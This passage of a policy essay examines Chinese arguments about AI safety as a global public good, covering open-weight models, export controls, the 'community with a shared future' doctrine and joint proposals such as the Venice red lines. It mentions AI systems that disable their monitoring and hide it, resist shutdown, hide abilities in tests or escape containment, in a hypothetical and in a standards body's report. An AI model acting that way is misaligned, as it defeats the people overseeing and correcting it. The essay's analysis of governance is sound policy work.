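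There is a serious moral case for the duty to provide AI. People in a country without AI gain nothing from the medical tools that other countries have made safe, and Xi warned in 2026 against "new historical injustice". But when a model is both useful and dangerous, a government that has promised to supply AI to the world needs a separate principle to explain why it is withholding that model. Point five of the action plan comes close to such a principle by limiting the free flow of technical resources to "non-sensitive" ones, but it does not define "sensitive".

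### Liu and Xu's list of safety goods

Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan wrote the most detailed Chinese inventory of AI safety public goods among the works discussed here. They teach or study at a school of Marxism in Chengdu, had funding from the National Social Science Fund, and published in a university journal in November 2025. Like Zhang Dongdong, they take their framework from the four adjectives of the official view of security. They start from the premise that the existing system of global governance lacks fair, effective and lasting international public goods, and that China is supplying them.

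They name six examples. Three are documents:

- the 2025 action plan;
- the Shanghai Consensus, a statement from an international dialogue of scientists on AI safety, held in the same month, about loss of control once AI surpasses human intelligence;
- version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2025, which adds forward-looking measures against loss of control and a way to grade risks as they change.

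The others are a supercomputing centre that China built as aid for Zimbabwe, a security operations centre that the Chinese company Sangfor has introduced in several Southeast Asian countries, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's "45-degree law", an approach to balancing safety with performance.

These are very different goods. Anyone can read the documents and the laboratory's research. The supercomputer is rival, because one institute's calculations take processor time from another's, and its operator can decide who uses it. Sangfor's system is a company's product that uses AI to detect attacks on computer networks, so it is mainly about cybersecurity, and Liu and Xu use the term "AI security" throughout their English abstract. Better computing may help Zimbabwe to develop, but Liu and Xu do not explain how it makes an AI system in Zimbabwe or anywhere else less likely to fail. The Shanghai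 Consensus deals most directly with catastrophic risk, and it came from an international meeting, so China can claim credit as host but hardly as sole supplier.

Liu and Xu's evidence is thin. They cite a report by the state news agency for the supercomputer, and a government body's collection of success stories for the laboratory's approach. They write that Sangfor's system has greatly improved threat detection in the region, but give no before-and-after figures. They also don't quote a foreign user or count the organisations that have adopted the safety framework. Their examples show that China has produced and delivered things, which is a fair test of supply, but showing that the world is safer would require evidence about the results.

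Earlier in the article, Liu and Xu complain that the rules on AI are mostly soft, consisting of principles, guidelines and initiatives that no strong mechanism enforces. Yet they later count similarly soft documents as public goods, namely a plan, a consensus statement and a voluntary framework. They endorse "common but differentiated" responsibilities, under which a country's duties should match its capabilities and international position. That principle could support demanding obligations for China, now one of the two leading AI powers, but they do not spell out any.

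### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the strongest candidate for a public good in AI, though Liu and Xu mention them only in passing and leave them off their list. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* defines an open-weight model as one whose weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, are free to download, use and modify. One user's copy does not slow down another's, and once thousands of people have the file, its developer cannot exclude anybody. Chinese companies have released more of these models, and better ones, than anyone else. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, developers had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing site Hugging Face by March 2026.

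Access still costs money. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. A university in a poor country may legally own a copy of such a model but lack the hardware to run it, though smaller models need less.

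One argument for openness is that users can adapt a model to their own language, keep sensitive data on their own machines, and go on working if a foreign company raises its prices or leaves the market. Liu and Xu add that DeepSeek's combination of high performance, low cost and open release gives latecomers a path to follow. Outside researchers can also study an open model's internal workings, which is much harder when a company offers access only through its own servers.

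China also benefits from supplying these models, so it need not be selfless to do so. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains how developers around the world improve Chinese models for free, which makes up for some of the computing power that American chip controls deny Chinese companies. Webster points to goodwill, investment and business for Chinese cloud services. This reasoning resembles the American case for paying for the polio vaccine and is the sort of calculation Liu Yi described in 2016.

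The same openness makes a dangerous release permanent. If a company finds people using its online service to plan attacks, it can block them, add a safeguard or shut the model down. It can do none of this to copies on other people's computers, and users can retrain those copies to remove the original safeguards. An open release is therefore non-excludable in its harms as well as its benefits, because a criminal group can download the model as freely as a hospital can.

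Countries supply too little of an ordinary public good because they ignore what others would gain, but they can release too many AI models because they ignore what others stand to lose. Suppose that releasing a model brings 3 units of benefit to the country that releases it and 1 to each of two others, while the added danger does 2 units of harm to each of the three. The releasing country gains 1 overall and goes ahead, but the other two lose 1 each, so the world as a whole is 1 worse off. If the danger does only 1 unit of harm to each country, the releasing country gains 2, the others break even, and the release is a good idea. Whether a release is a good idea therefore depends on how dangerous the particular model is, which someone has to find out beforehand.

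Beijing seems to have found the danger tolerable so far. Webster cites an assessment by the American and British governments that recent top Chinese models lagged significantly in offensive cyber abilities, and infers from the continuing releases that Chinese officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. That judgement applies only to those models, and the next ones will be more capable. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recommends that governments test every model, open or closed, for loss of control and for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and make market access depend on the results. Such tests would supply the missing principle for deciding when to release a model and when to withhold it. But barring a model from one country's market does not remove copies elsewhere, so tests in the country of release matter most.

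### Beijing's limits on release

In July 2026, Chinese officials talked with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reported that the talks covered both open and closed models. Days later, in a speech in Shanghai, Xi encouraged open source and called for better measures against loss of control.

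A formal proposal followed on 16 October, when two ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities, according to a question-and-answer text from China's Ministry of Commerce (2026). It would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The ministry justified the AI controls partly by the need to keep AI under human control and protect the "common security of humanity". Its examples, however, concern cyberattacks and state secrets, and none involves a model that might escape control by itself.

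Companies must already register before they export any of the listed technologies. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) quotes a state-affiliated account as saying that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, registered within a week for open release and overseas licensing. Catherine Thorbecke concludes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is not stopping the flow of models but is making clear that it could. A model is therefore non-excludable only after its release, since until then the Chinese state can block access to it worldwide.

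The ministry also promises to ease exports to WAICO members for capacity building and technology sharing. Technology that members can get more easily is a club good by the standard Cheng Ming and Liu Xuelian applied to American security guarantees.

A Chinese company that wants to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would need an export licence. If it publishes restricted technology as open source, the ministry proposes an automatic licence, which it describes as close to approval on filing. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and the outright bans would presumably still apply. This makes sense as a way to encourage open-source development. To guard against catastrophic risk, however, the stricter rule should apply to open source, because a company can stop supporting one customer but cannot take back a file it has published.

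## The "community with a shared future" argument applied to AI catastrophe

Once a company has published a dangerous model, people everywhere face the risk, including those whose governments had no say in the release. Chinese writers often use the doctrine of a community with a shared future for mankind to explain why such decisions concern the whole world. According to the doctrine, countries' fates are tied together and governments should act jointly. The doctrine took shape well before Chinese officials said much about AI.

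### From a party congress to AI policy

Chinese authors usually credit the doctrine to Xi Jinping. In *新全球主义* ("New globalism"), Li Lingyu of Xiamen University begins the doctrine's history in March 2013, when Xi told an audience at a Moscow university that humanity was increasingly becoming a community of shared destiny. Xi set out the idea at length at the UN General Assembly in September 2015 and returned to it in two speeches in Switzerland in early 2017. Later that year it appeared in the report to the party's 19th congress.

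Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, had already used the phrase in the report to the 18th congress in 2012. Hu called for "awareness" of such a community and asked countries to consider others' reasonable concerns while pursuing their own interests. Cai Tuo (2018), a specialist on globalisation at the China University of Political Science and Law, quotes the passage in *世界主义与人类命运共同体的比较分析* ("A comparative analysis of cosmopolitanism and the community with a shared future").

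Cai Tuo also denies that China invented the idea. He finds a "community of mortals" in the fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham, and a common human fate in the writings of Aurelio Peccei, who founded the Club of Rome. His most interesting precedent is a statement in the *New York Times* by the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, an American campaign group, which declared that the sovereignty of the human community comes before that of any nation-state. The committee was also arguing from the danger of catastrophe, but the Chinese government, unlike the committee, wants states to cooperate with their sovereignty intact.

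That attachment to sovereignty is long-standing in Chinese diplomacy. Wang Yiwei and Jiang Yang (2022), in *人类命运共同体如何通"三统"?* ("How does the shared-future community connect three traditions?"), call the doctrine the core of Xi's diplomatic thought. They link it to the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China has promoted since the 1950s. These principles include respect for sovereignty and non-interference in other countries' affairs.

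Xi launched a version of the doctrine for cyberspace in December 2015 at the World Internet Conference, an annual meeting in China. Cai Cuihong (2017), in *网络空间命运共同体* ("The shared-future community in cyberspace"), treats it as a logical extension of the main doctrine. She writes that the community in cyberspace is already an unavoidable fact, in which all prosper or suffer together, but also that countries should build it. Both claims can be true if "community" means interdependence in the first and cooperation in the second. But using one word for both makes it easy to move from saying that countries' fates are linked to saying that they have obligations to each other, without arguing for the second claim.

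China applied the "community with a shared future" doctrine to AI in 2023. In July, it proposed five principles to the UN Security Council: ethics first, safety and controllability, fairness, openness, and peaceful use. SIIS, the Shanghai think tank, described these principles as a reflection of the doctrine in AI in *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* ("Building international rules for AI development", 2023). In October, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative named the shared-future community as its goal.

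### Cosmopolitanism, existential risk and tianxia

Cosmopolitanism is the view that all human beings belong to one moral community. Wang Yunfang (2018), in *民族化世界主义* ("Nationalised cosmopolitanism"), uses the philosopher Thomas Pogge's definition, in which moral concern is ultimately for human beings, each of equal worth. If a foreign company's AI system endangers a farmer in Peru, a cosmopolitan would say that the company and its government owe something to the farmer. Under a doctrine about relations between states, they owe it to Peru, and the farmer depends on the Peruvian government to take up the case.

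Cai Tuo draws the same contrast. He traces cosmopolitanism to individualism and universalism, and the Chinese doctrine to universalism and communitarianism, the view that people get their identity and values from the groups they belong to. In international relations, the group that matters is the state, and he acknowledges that the individual "seems to have been forgotten". A major state grant funded his research, and the official formula did not require him to make that remark.

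He resolves this by distinguishing two versions of the community. In one, states remain the members and share interests and responsibilities but avoid discussing common values. He calls this version incomplete, a reformed kind of realism, and gives Hu's 2012 passage as an example. In the other, humanity is the subject, with interests of its own, and common values are essential. He proposes starting with the first and moving towards the second as supranational bodies gradually take over work that governments now do. He does not think this has to end in a world government.

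Western discussion of existential risk starts from the size of the loss, since an existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The SIIS paper cites the statement in its discussion of technical safety and doesn't dispute it. But accepting the statement doesn't commit anyone to a view on who should make the decisions. Someone who believes in existential risk might favour a treaty, or might want the most careful country to get far ahead of the rest. The Chinese doctrine, by contrast, is specific about who decides but contains little about how bad the outcome might be.

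Readers outside China may also confuse the doctrine with tianxia (天下, "all under heaven"), an ancient term that the philosopher Zhao Tingyang has turned into a theory of world government. *Rethinking Empire from a Chinese Concept 'All-under-Heaven'* (Zhao, 2006) gives the term three meanings: the earth, people's hearts and a world institution. It also proposes "world-ness" as a principle that goes beyond "internationality". In *A Political Philosophy of World* (2008), Zhao complains that "our supposed world is still a non-world" because it has no political institution that everybody accepts. The official doctrine relies on consultation among sovereign states, which is a form of internationality, so by Zhao's standard it would leave this problem unsolved.

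Zhao has applied the theory to AI. According to Ding's *The Bostrom of China*, Zhao regards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as an existential risk. He wants energy so abundant that people and machines need not compete for it, a device that destroys any AI that tries to alter its own programming, and a tianxia system to handle the politics. The last demand follows from the others, since somebody would have to make sure every developer installed the device.

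Other Chinese scholars tend to blur tianxia and the shared-future community. Zhang Xiaofeng and Yu Yanhong (2024) find the shared-future community already present in the Confucian view of tianxia (*儒家天下观中的人类命运共同体意蕴及其当代启示*, "The shared-future community in the Confucian view of all under heaven"). Both ideas are also useful for criticising the United States. China Books Review's *All Under Heaven* (2025) suggests that tianxia matters to the Chinese state mainly because it discredits the American-led order. That may explain why officials tolerate a theory whose proposed world institution would limit China's sovereignty too.

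### The argument in five steps

Put in order, the argument from the doctrine to joint management of AI catastrophe runs as follows:

1. Catastrophic harm from AI crosses borders.
2. No state can protect itself from such harm alone.
3. States therefore share an interest in preventing it.
4. A shared interest creates shared duties.
5. States should settle what those duties are by consultation, as sovereign equals.

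In 2025 the World Internet Conference published an unusually full version of this argument, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, by Zeng Yi, Wang Zhengqi and colleagues (2025). It was part of a programme that Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Zeng and colleagues take catastrophe more seriously than most Chinese writers on AI governance do. They warn of threats to strategic security, peace "and even human survival", and expect the danger to become global as AI approaches superintelligence. On this basis they argue for a UN-centred system and a shared future for humankind.

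### Does the danger make a common interest?

For step 1, Zeng Yi and colleagues describe failures that could spread through energy, transport, finance and communications, as well as autonomous weapons that could escalate a local conflict. Their figures give weaker support, because many local failures don't amount to a worldwide one. The European Union's cybersecurity agency recorded 11,079 attacks in a year, of which 322 (about 3 per cent) affected more than one member state, and the count covers cyberattacks of every kind. Known AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, but the most common types involved technical reliability, digital security, privacy and transparency.

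Step 1 is much stronger for a few dangers. A pathogen designed with AI would spread like any other, and an AI system that had escaped human control could copy itself to computers abroad. But neither the incident counts nor the doctrine is evidence that these things can happen.

Zeng Yi and colleagues support step 2 with the "barrel effect", a Chinese metaphor in which a barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave. They write that a gap in one country's regulation could grow into a risk for the whole world. But restraint at the frontier depends only on the few countries able to build frontier systems.

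The two leading AI powers can also do a good deal alone. Either could remove a large part of the danger to its own people and everyone else by stopping its own companies from releasing a dangerous model. But neither can, on its own, make itself safe from the other, so Step 2 is true if it means that no state can protect itself completely. Small countries depend on others for almost all their protection from frontier AI, which makes bargaining between them and the two leading powers very unequal.

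A powerful state might also try to control the others instead of cooperating with them. Zeng Yi and colleagues reply that export controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and may damage the lead of the country that imposes them. If they are right, step 2 becomes stronger, because states cannot rely on coercion in place of agreement.

Zhang Dongdong's 2024 article, which matches three deficits in AI governance to three Chinese initiatives, contains good evidence against a simple reading of step 3. In describing the security deficit, Zhang reports that some countries worry about long-term threats to survival and others about present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and leaked data. Countries also disagree about whether to put safety or growth first, and some want to ban military AI while others fear falling behind and resist strict limits. These governments may all want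 to avoid catastrophe, but they disagree about how likely it is and what they would give up to prevent it.

Zhang's own priorities seem closer to the second group's. The article mentions AI escaping human control when it introduces the development problem, alongside changes in employment and the digital divide, but not in the corresponding list of security risks. None of the three deficits is specifically about catastrophe. The development deficit is about unequal technology, Western control of the rules and American sanctions, and the civilization deficit is about clashing values.

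Agreement that a danger exists has also had disappointing results. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong 2025), written for Tsinghua's CISS, describes how scientists and policymakers from China, the United States and Europe "nodded gravely" in Shanghai when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI might threaten human survival. Dong calls this consensus only apparent. Each government could sincerely agree and still prefer that the other side slow down first. Under step 3, states therefore share an interest in avoiding disaster but have a strong conflict of interest over who makes the sacrifices.

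### From interest to duty

Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. Hu's 2012 passage includes an old Chinese image of people crossing a river in the same boat. If the boat is leaking, everyone aboard has a good reason to bail out water because they all want to reach the bank, but this shared interest doesn't yet settle who owes what to whom.

Several other facts could settle what each passenger owes the others. If they agreed to take turns bailing, each has a duty to keep that promise. If one of them made the hole, that passenger should repair it, whatever anybody agreed. A passenger who stays dry while the others work is being unfair to them, and one who holds the only bucket can be expected to use it. None of these duties comes from the shared wish to stay afloat.

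The source of the duty determines who has to act on AI. If duties come from promises, only the states that sign an agreement have any. If they come from creating the danger, most fall on the countries whose companies build the most capable systems, chiefly the United States and China. If they come from fairness, every country that benefits from others' restraint should contribute. A government that speaks only of a shared future can avoid choosing among these sources and working out its own share.

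A defender of the doctrine could answer that members of a real community, like members of a family, owe one another help without any contract. Cai Tuo's account makes that answer hard to use, because he thinks a genuine community needs common values as well as common interests and responsibilities, and he finds that the state-based version avoids values. He considers this reasonable for now because it prevents quarrels. But leaving out values also removes much of what might lead states with a common problem to owe one another that kind of help.

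Sun Laibin of Peking University makes a still more modest claim. In *论"人类命运共同体"与马克思共同体思想的关系* ("On the relation between the shared-future community and Marx's idea of community"), Sun describes the shared-future community as a "community of interests" for meeting common challenges while socialism and capitalism coexist. Such a community lasts only as long as its members' interests agree. A government that believes it is about to win the race for superintelligence, and can control the result, may decide that its interests no longer agree with those of other countries.

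Giving step 4 a basis that doesn't require a community would repair the argument. A government that lets its companies build something that might kill people abroad is exposing those people to danger, and so owes them care. This duty still depends on the harm crossing borders, as in step 1, but it holds even between countries that dislike each other and share no values. It is heaviest for the countries that create the most risk, as Liu and Xu's "common but differentiated" responsibilities would also imply if the two applied that principle to China.

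Zeng Yi and colleagues do name duties. States should take part in compliance reviews and report regularly on their conduct. Companies should open themselves to safety audits and meet mandatory transparency rules, and research institutions should accept independent ethical review. They propose treaties and regional agreements to make these duties binding. A state would then be bound because it had signed, and the shared interest would be its motive for signing. That role for the shared interest is more defensible than the one it has in step 4.

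### Sovereign equals and outside inspectors

Consultation among equals is well justified because people who may suffer from a technology should have some say in how others use it, and because a government that helped write a rule is more likely to keep it. The SIIS authors add that developing countries often have to accept standards that richer ones wrote. Fu and Zhang, in *Cosmopolitanism and Beyond*, likewise begin their Chinese view of global justice from the diversity of the world's institutions, cultures and values.

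A promise to keep a dangerous model off the market does little good if nobody outside the country can check whether the model is in use. An inspector would need access to tests, staff and perhaps data centres, which a government is likely to regard as matters of national security.

Sovereignty does not rule out inspection, because a sovereign state can consent to it, as many have done with nuclear material. But a state can also refuse, limit what inspectors see, or withdraw. If decisions require consensus, the government under suspicion can block an inspection of itself. The resulting delay might be tolerable in a dispute over labelling standards but disastrous if a developer was losing control of a system.

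Zeng Yi and colleagues endorse sovereign equality, but they also want "strong and authoritative" compliance review and emergency measures that could suspend hazardous research or halt a dangerous deployment. They leave open whether anyone could impose these measures on a government that objected. If nobody could, the measures would work only in countries already willing to stop.

The SIIS report, written by a team of seven led by Lu Chuanying, leans further towards sovereignty. It sets out three Chinese values for AI rules. The first, the basic direction, is the safe and orderly development of the technology, and regulation must not sacrifice technical progress. The second, the core, is "responsible AI", which should be controllable, transparent and open to audit. The third is openness and cooperation, where common standards depend on "full respect" for each country's governance principles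 and practices. Under a strict reading of that condition, an inspector could hardly report that a country's practice was unsafe, but the problem would not arise if the condition only allows countries to reach the same level of safety by different methods.

Equality is also hard to reconcile with some of the authors' other advice. They criticise the United States, Britain and the Netherlands for trying to monopolise rule-making, then advise China to compete for the leading role. More usefully, they recommend "stability" talks between China and other leading AI powers to prevent misjudgement. These talks would leave out most of the world's formally equal states but include the countries with the most dangerous systems.

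The two Chinese texts differ on Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the best-known attempt to bring such countries together. Writing before the summit, the SIIS authors suspected that its real purpose was joint British and American leadership. Zhang Dongdong, writing afterwards, praised the unprecedented consensus in its declaration and wanted countries to build on it. So scholars who use the same doctrine can judge the same institution differently, and their judgements can change with events.

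### What the security formula would forbid

The Chinese government says security should be "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable". Common security means protecting every country's security, with none gaining at another's expense. Comprehensive security covers newer dangers, such as epidemics and cyberattacks, as well as war. Cooperative security means relying on dialogue and negotiation, and sustainable security means using development to remove the causes of conflict.

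The formula is the first of six commitments in China's Global Security Initiative. Zhang Dongdong lists the others as respect for sovereignty, adherence to the UN Charter, attention to every country's "legitimate security concerns", peaceful settlement of disputes, and attention to traditional and non-traditional threats. Zhang contrasts these commitments with a Western pursuit of "absolute security", in which allies form exclusive groups and neglect the safety of outsiders. Zhang applies the formula to AI by calling for systems that people can audit, monitor and trace, for shared definitions of technical terms, and for talks to prevent an arms race.

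Applied strictly, the formula would forbid much more. No country could seek a decisive military lead in AI, since that would make its rivals less safe. A government that used AI to find flaws in widely used software could not keep those flaws secret for its own hackers to exploit. Above all, no government could let a company deploy a system that it had good reason to think might escape control, however much the country stood to gain. A treaty on catastrophic AI risk would need a rule close to this last one, which follows from a formula that Beijing already endorses.

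Chinese authors more often use the formula against American chip controls. They have a case, because those controls are meant to keep China weaker in a field that matters for its defence. But common security, applied strictly, would raise the same question about the export controls that China's own ministries proposed in October 2026. Both governments would answer that their controls keep dangerous technology out of the wrong hands. The phrase "legitimate security concerns" can't be used to settle the dispute, because the Initiative's six commitments don't specify who decides which concerns are legitimate.

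The cooperative part creates a harder problem when a government refuses to talk. If that government is about to switch on a system that most experts consider uncontrollable, common security would justify stopping it, but cooperative security would rule out sabotage or an attack. Only the UN Security Council could lawfully order force, and any of its five permanent members, including the two leading AI powers, could veto the order. The formula gives governments good reasons to settle such questions early, but very little guidance if they don't.

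### The human-rights objection

Critics of the doctrine argue that respect for sovereignty protects governments from their own people. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, argues in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that China's multilateralism rests on "cyber sovereignty", a model of digital governance "functionally unencumbered by international human rights law and internet freedom principles". On this view, respecting each state's choices means in practice deferring to state control of information. Caster expects the model to spread less through declarations than through training officials, setting technical standards and building networks, which gradually change what counts as good practice.

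This matters for catastrophic risk as well as for free speech. Employees, journalists and independent researchers often reveal that a product is dangerous. If a government can silence them in the name of anquan, foreign governments lose a source of warning that official reports can't fully replace. The secrecy around SARS showed how much losing such warnings can harm other countries.

The Chinese reply is that civilisations are equal and diverse. Zhang Dongdong argues that Western governments present their own values as universal, build them into AI rules and use them to form alliances against China. Zhang holds that diversity can help improve governance and that no country should force its model on another. Zhang also accepts that humanity has some common values, and recommends UNESCO's 2021 ethics guidelines for AI as a universal framework, noting that they call for respect for human rights,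 fundamental freedoms and human dignity. According to the SIIS authors, all 193 member states had adopted the guidelines.

That concession limits the reply, which works against a government that treats its own political system as a condition for technical cooperation but doesn't answer a Chinese or Russian citizen who appeals to the rights in the UNESCO text. This is because Zhang defends diversity between countries, which a government can invoke abroad while suppressing diversity at home. Cai Tuo identifies the same gap from within Chinese scholarship in the remark about the forgotten individual.

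Caster's objection has limits too. He describes China's bid for leadership in AI governance as "more aspirational than impactful" so far, and the danger he describes lies mostly in the future. Countries can cooperate on loss of control without agreeing about censorship, much as rival powers have signed arms-control treaties. Their agreement would need to define the dangers it covers and leave out political content. The word anquan makes that harder because it covers both loss of control and political content.

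### A dangerous flaw at home

Suppose a government's testers find that their country's leading AI model sometimes disables the software that monitors it and then hides this. Hospitals and ministries abroad also use the model. Must the government tell other countries?

Common security suggests that the government must report the flaw, since silence would protect the country's reputation while leaving foreign users at risk. Hu's 2012 passage also supports reporting, because it is surely reasonable not to want a deceptive model running in a hospital. But under step 5, states settle their duties by consultation, and no consultation has yet produced a duty to report such flaws. The government could classify the finding on national security grounds, offer to discuss a reporting rule later, and still claim to be faithful to the doctrine.

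The other ways of thinking give clearer answers. A cosmopolitan would say the patients are owed a warning, even if their government would prefer not to hear it. Someone concerned with existential risk would ask whether disclosure makes catastrophe less likely, and might tell only rival developers, in private. In Zhao's system, a world institution could presumably demand the test results.

Secrecy is partly justified because a full description of the flaw could help attackers. But the government could tell users to disconnect the model from critical equipment without explaining how to trigger the fault. It could then share the details with the few people able to repair it.

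If the flaw comes from a training method that foreign developers also use, self-interest may be enough to make the government warn them, because their models could endanger its own citizens. The case is harder if only the home model has the flaw. The country would then lose sales and prestige by disclosing it, while much of the danger would fall on foreigners. States' interests diverge in this case, so a duty to disclose that comes only from shared interests no longer protects the foreign hospitals, while a duty that comes from exposing others to danger still applies.

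Zeng Yi and colleagues come close to requiring a warning. They want to encourage "proactive disclosure" of safety incidents, and elsewhere they would oblige companies and research institutions to share information about risks. One of their models is the nuclear convention that requires states to immediately report an accident that may affect safety in other countries. But a flaw found in testing is not yet an accident, so a government bound by a direct copy of that convention could stay silent until somebody was hurt. To cover such flaws, the duty to report would have to begin when testers find them, and governments would have to accept that duty before any of them had a reason to hide one.

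## Proposals for managing catastrophic AI risks jointly

Chinese scholars, scientists and officials have proposed several measures against catastrophic AI risks, including a duty to warn other countries about a dangerous model. They mostly name the same dangers: people losing control of AI, small groups using it to make biological weapons or attack computer networks, and a military clash that begins with an AI incident. The leading powers would have to give up more to deal with some of these dangers than with others.

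Misuse by small groups is the easiest risk to oppose jointly. Tsinghua CISS warns that individuals could gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, and argues that neither China nor the United States would benefit. After the two countries' presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly spoke of a protocol to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The two governments may find it harder to agree on a remedy, because the surest way to keep a model from such groups is not to publish it, and Chinese companies rely on open release more than American ones do.

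Governments have to limit or explain their own conduct to prevent military escalation. CISS points out that major powers that already distrust each other could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, but their agreement does not cover cyberattacks.

Loss of control is harder still, because restraint has to come from the leading companies and the governments that want them to win. Chinese officials have become more specific about this danger. In September 2026 TC260, the country's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, wrote that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" that includes "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help make better ones. It also described industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities in tests or broke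 out of containment. These passages appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American advocacy group that chose them because they are encouraging. The quotation on self-improvement is from page 49 of the Chinese document.

### Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and the founding chair of CISS, treats rivalry between states as a safety problem. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) describes two levels of concern in China, the failures of AI applications already in use and the risks of future systems, and adds geopolitical interference as a third. She recalls telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that people should be able to keep AI under control if China and the United States worked together with the rest of humanity. If the two countries used advanced AI against each other,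 she told him, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

Fu proposes that China and the United States cooperate, ideally by combining American strength in frontier research with Chinese strength in applying AI. She also favours open-source development because it helps people find flaws sooner. Yoshua Bengio, a leading Canadian AI scientist on the same panel in Paris, had reservations, warning that bad actors could misuse open models. Fu thinks both countries must act but blames Washington for the breakdown. She is right that rivalry makes the other dangers worse, since a government that fears its rival has less reason to slow down or share information. Her argument is also convenient for Beijing, because it casts American technology controls as a safety hazard and she names nothing that China should do differently.

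Xue Lan discussed the same subject with the party newspaper *People's Daily* in July 2026, in an interview that Pekingnology (2026) published in English. He divides the risks into misuse, loss of control and AI's wider effects on society. He calls loss of control "the most concerning" and believes it has already begun to emerge. He particularly fears that AI could start improving itself without human engineers, after which nobody could know how capable it might become. "That is a stage that must be avoided," he said. Asked whether a pause in development could work, he described this danger but did not answer yes or no.

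Xue wants governments to prepare in advance and people to keep ultimate control of AI systems. He sees the United Nations as the source of legitimacy and WAICO as a way to turn ideas into action. He expects China to lead. He observes that perhaps only China and the United States have the talent and computing power to build frontier models, but he sees "little reason to expect more" from the Americans at present.

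Xue cites China's many companies developing frontier AI as evidence that it can lead. A loss of control could also begin at those companies, but he does not discuss what they should refrain from building. He gives his own views on loss of control in only two of the interview's nine parts, while much of the rest concerns development, the Global South and the party's foresight. Xi had publicly raised loss of control earlier that month, so the subject was politically safe, but Xue went further by ranking it as the greatest concern.

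In *Global AI regulations needed urgently to ensure future human safety* (2023), Zeng Yi puts more of the duty on developers, arguing that they have an obligation to ensure that AI does not pose existential risks. He writes that superintelligence might in the long run regard people as people regard ants, and that many believe it would compete with people for resources. He considers nearer dangers more urgent. An AI that does not understand life and death could make a lethal mistake that nobody notices in time, or people could use it to inflame hatred or run autonomous weapons. He calls for "extreme and stress testing" and a Global AI Safety Committee that would include every country.

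In 2023 Zeng Yi still hoped that starting research early would be enough to deal with superintelligence. According to MIRI, he warned on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that there was still no practical way to make it safe enough. His committee would give the countries at risk a voice, but he does not explain what it could do about a developer whose system failed a stress test.

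### The scientists' plan from Venice

Chinese and Western scientists had worked out a much more detailed plan in September 2024 in Venice, at the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the Safe AI Forum organises. Participants included Andrew Yao, Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. They warned that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and concluded that the world must recognise AI safety as a global public good. Gardels reproduces their recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

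The plan builds on "red lines" from the group's previous meeting, in Beijing, under which developers should not build systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The scientists would also set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model may be close to a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing.

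If a system crossed a threshold, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned demonstration that the system's design makes harm unlikely. The state could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. After release, automated checks would monitor the model and shut it down safely if someone used it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

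The scientists want an international body that brings national AI safety authorities together. It would ensure that states adopt at least model registration, disclosure and tripwires. Later it could set standards for verifying that states enforce their own rules, and countries could deny market access to those that do not comply. According to Barrett, similar trade penalties helped the ozone treaty succeed. The scientists also propose independent funds for safety and verification research, which should eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

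Fu and Xue mostly discuss which countries should cooperate, whereas the Venice scientists specify what a developer must prove, to whom and at what stage. Some of that difference arises because a newspaper interview leaves little room for technical design. The scientists are vaguer about politics. They do not name the founding members of their international body, set a date or divide the costs among governments, and they cannot bind any state. They also do not explain how to get a major power to accept market penalties. The Chinese government, which opposes "unilateral coercive measures", would presumably insist that penalties be decided collectively, and under a consensus rule the offender could block them.

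The plan depends little on the public-good label. The scientists use it to argue that governance must be global, but they assign the heaviest duties to frontier developers and the authorities that oversee them. This avoids the problem Blomquist and colleagues raised, that assigning a duty to all humanity lets the most powerful companies and states avoid responsibility.

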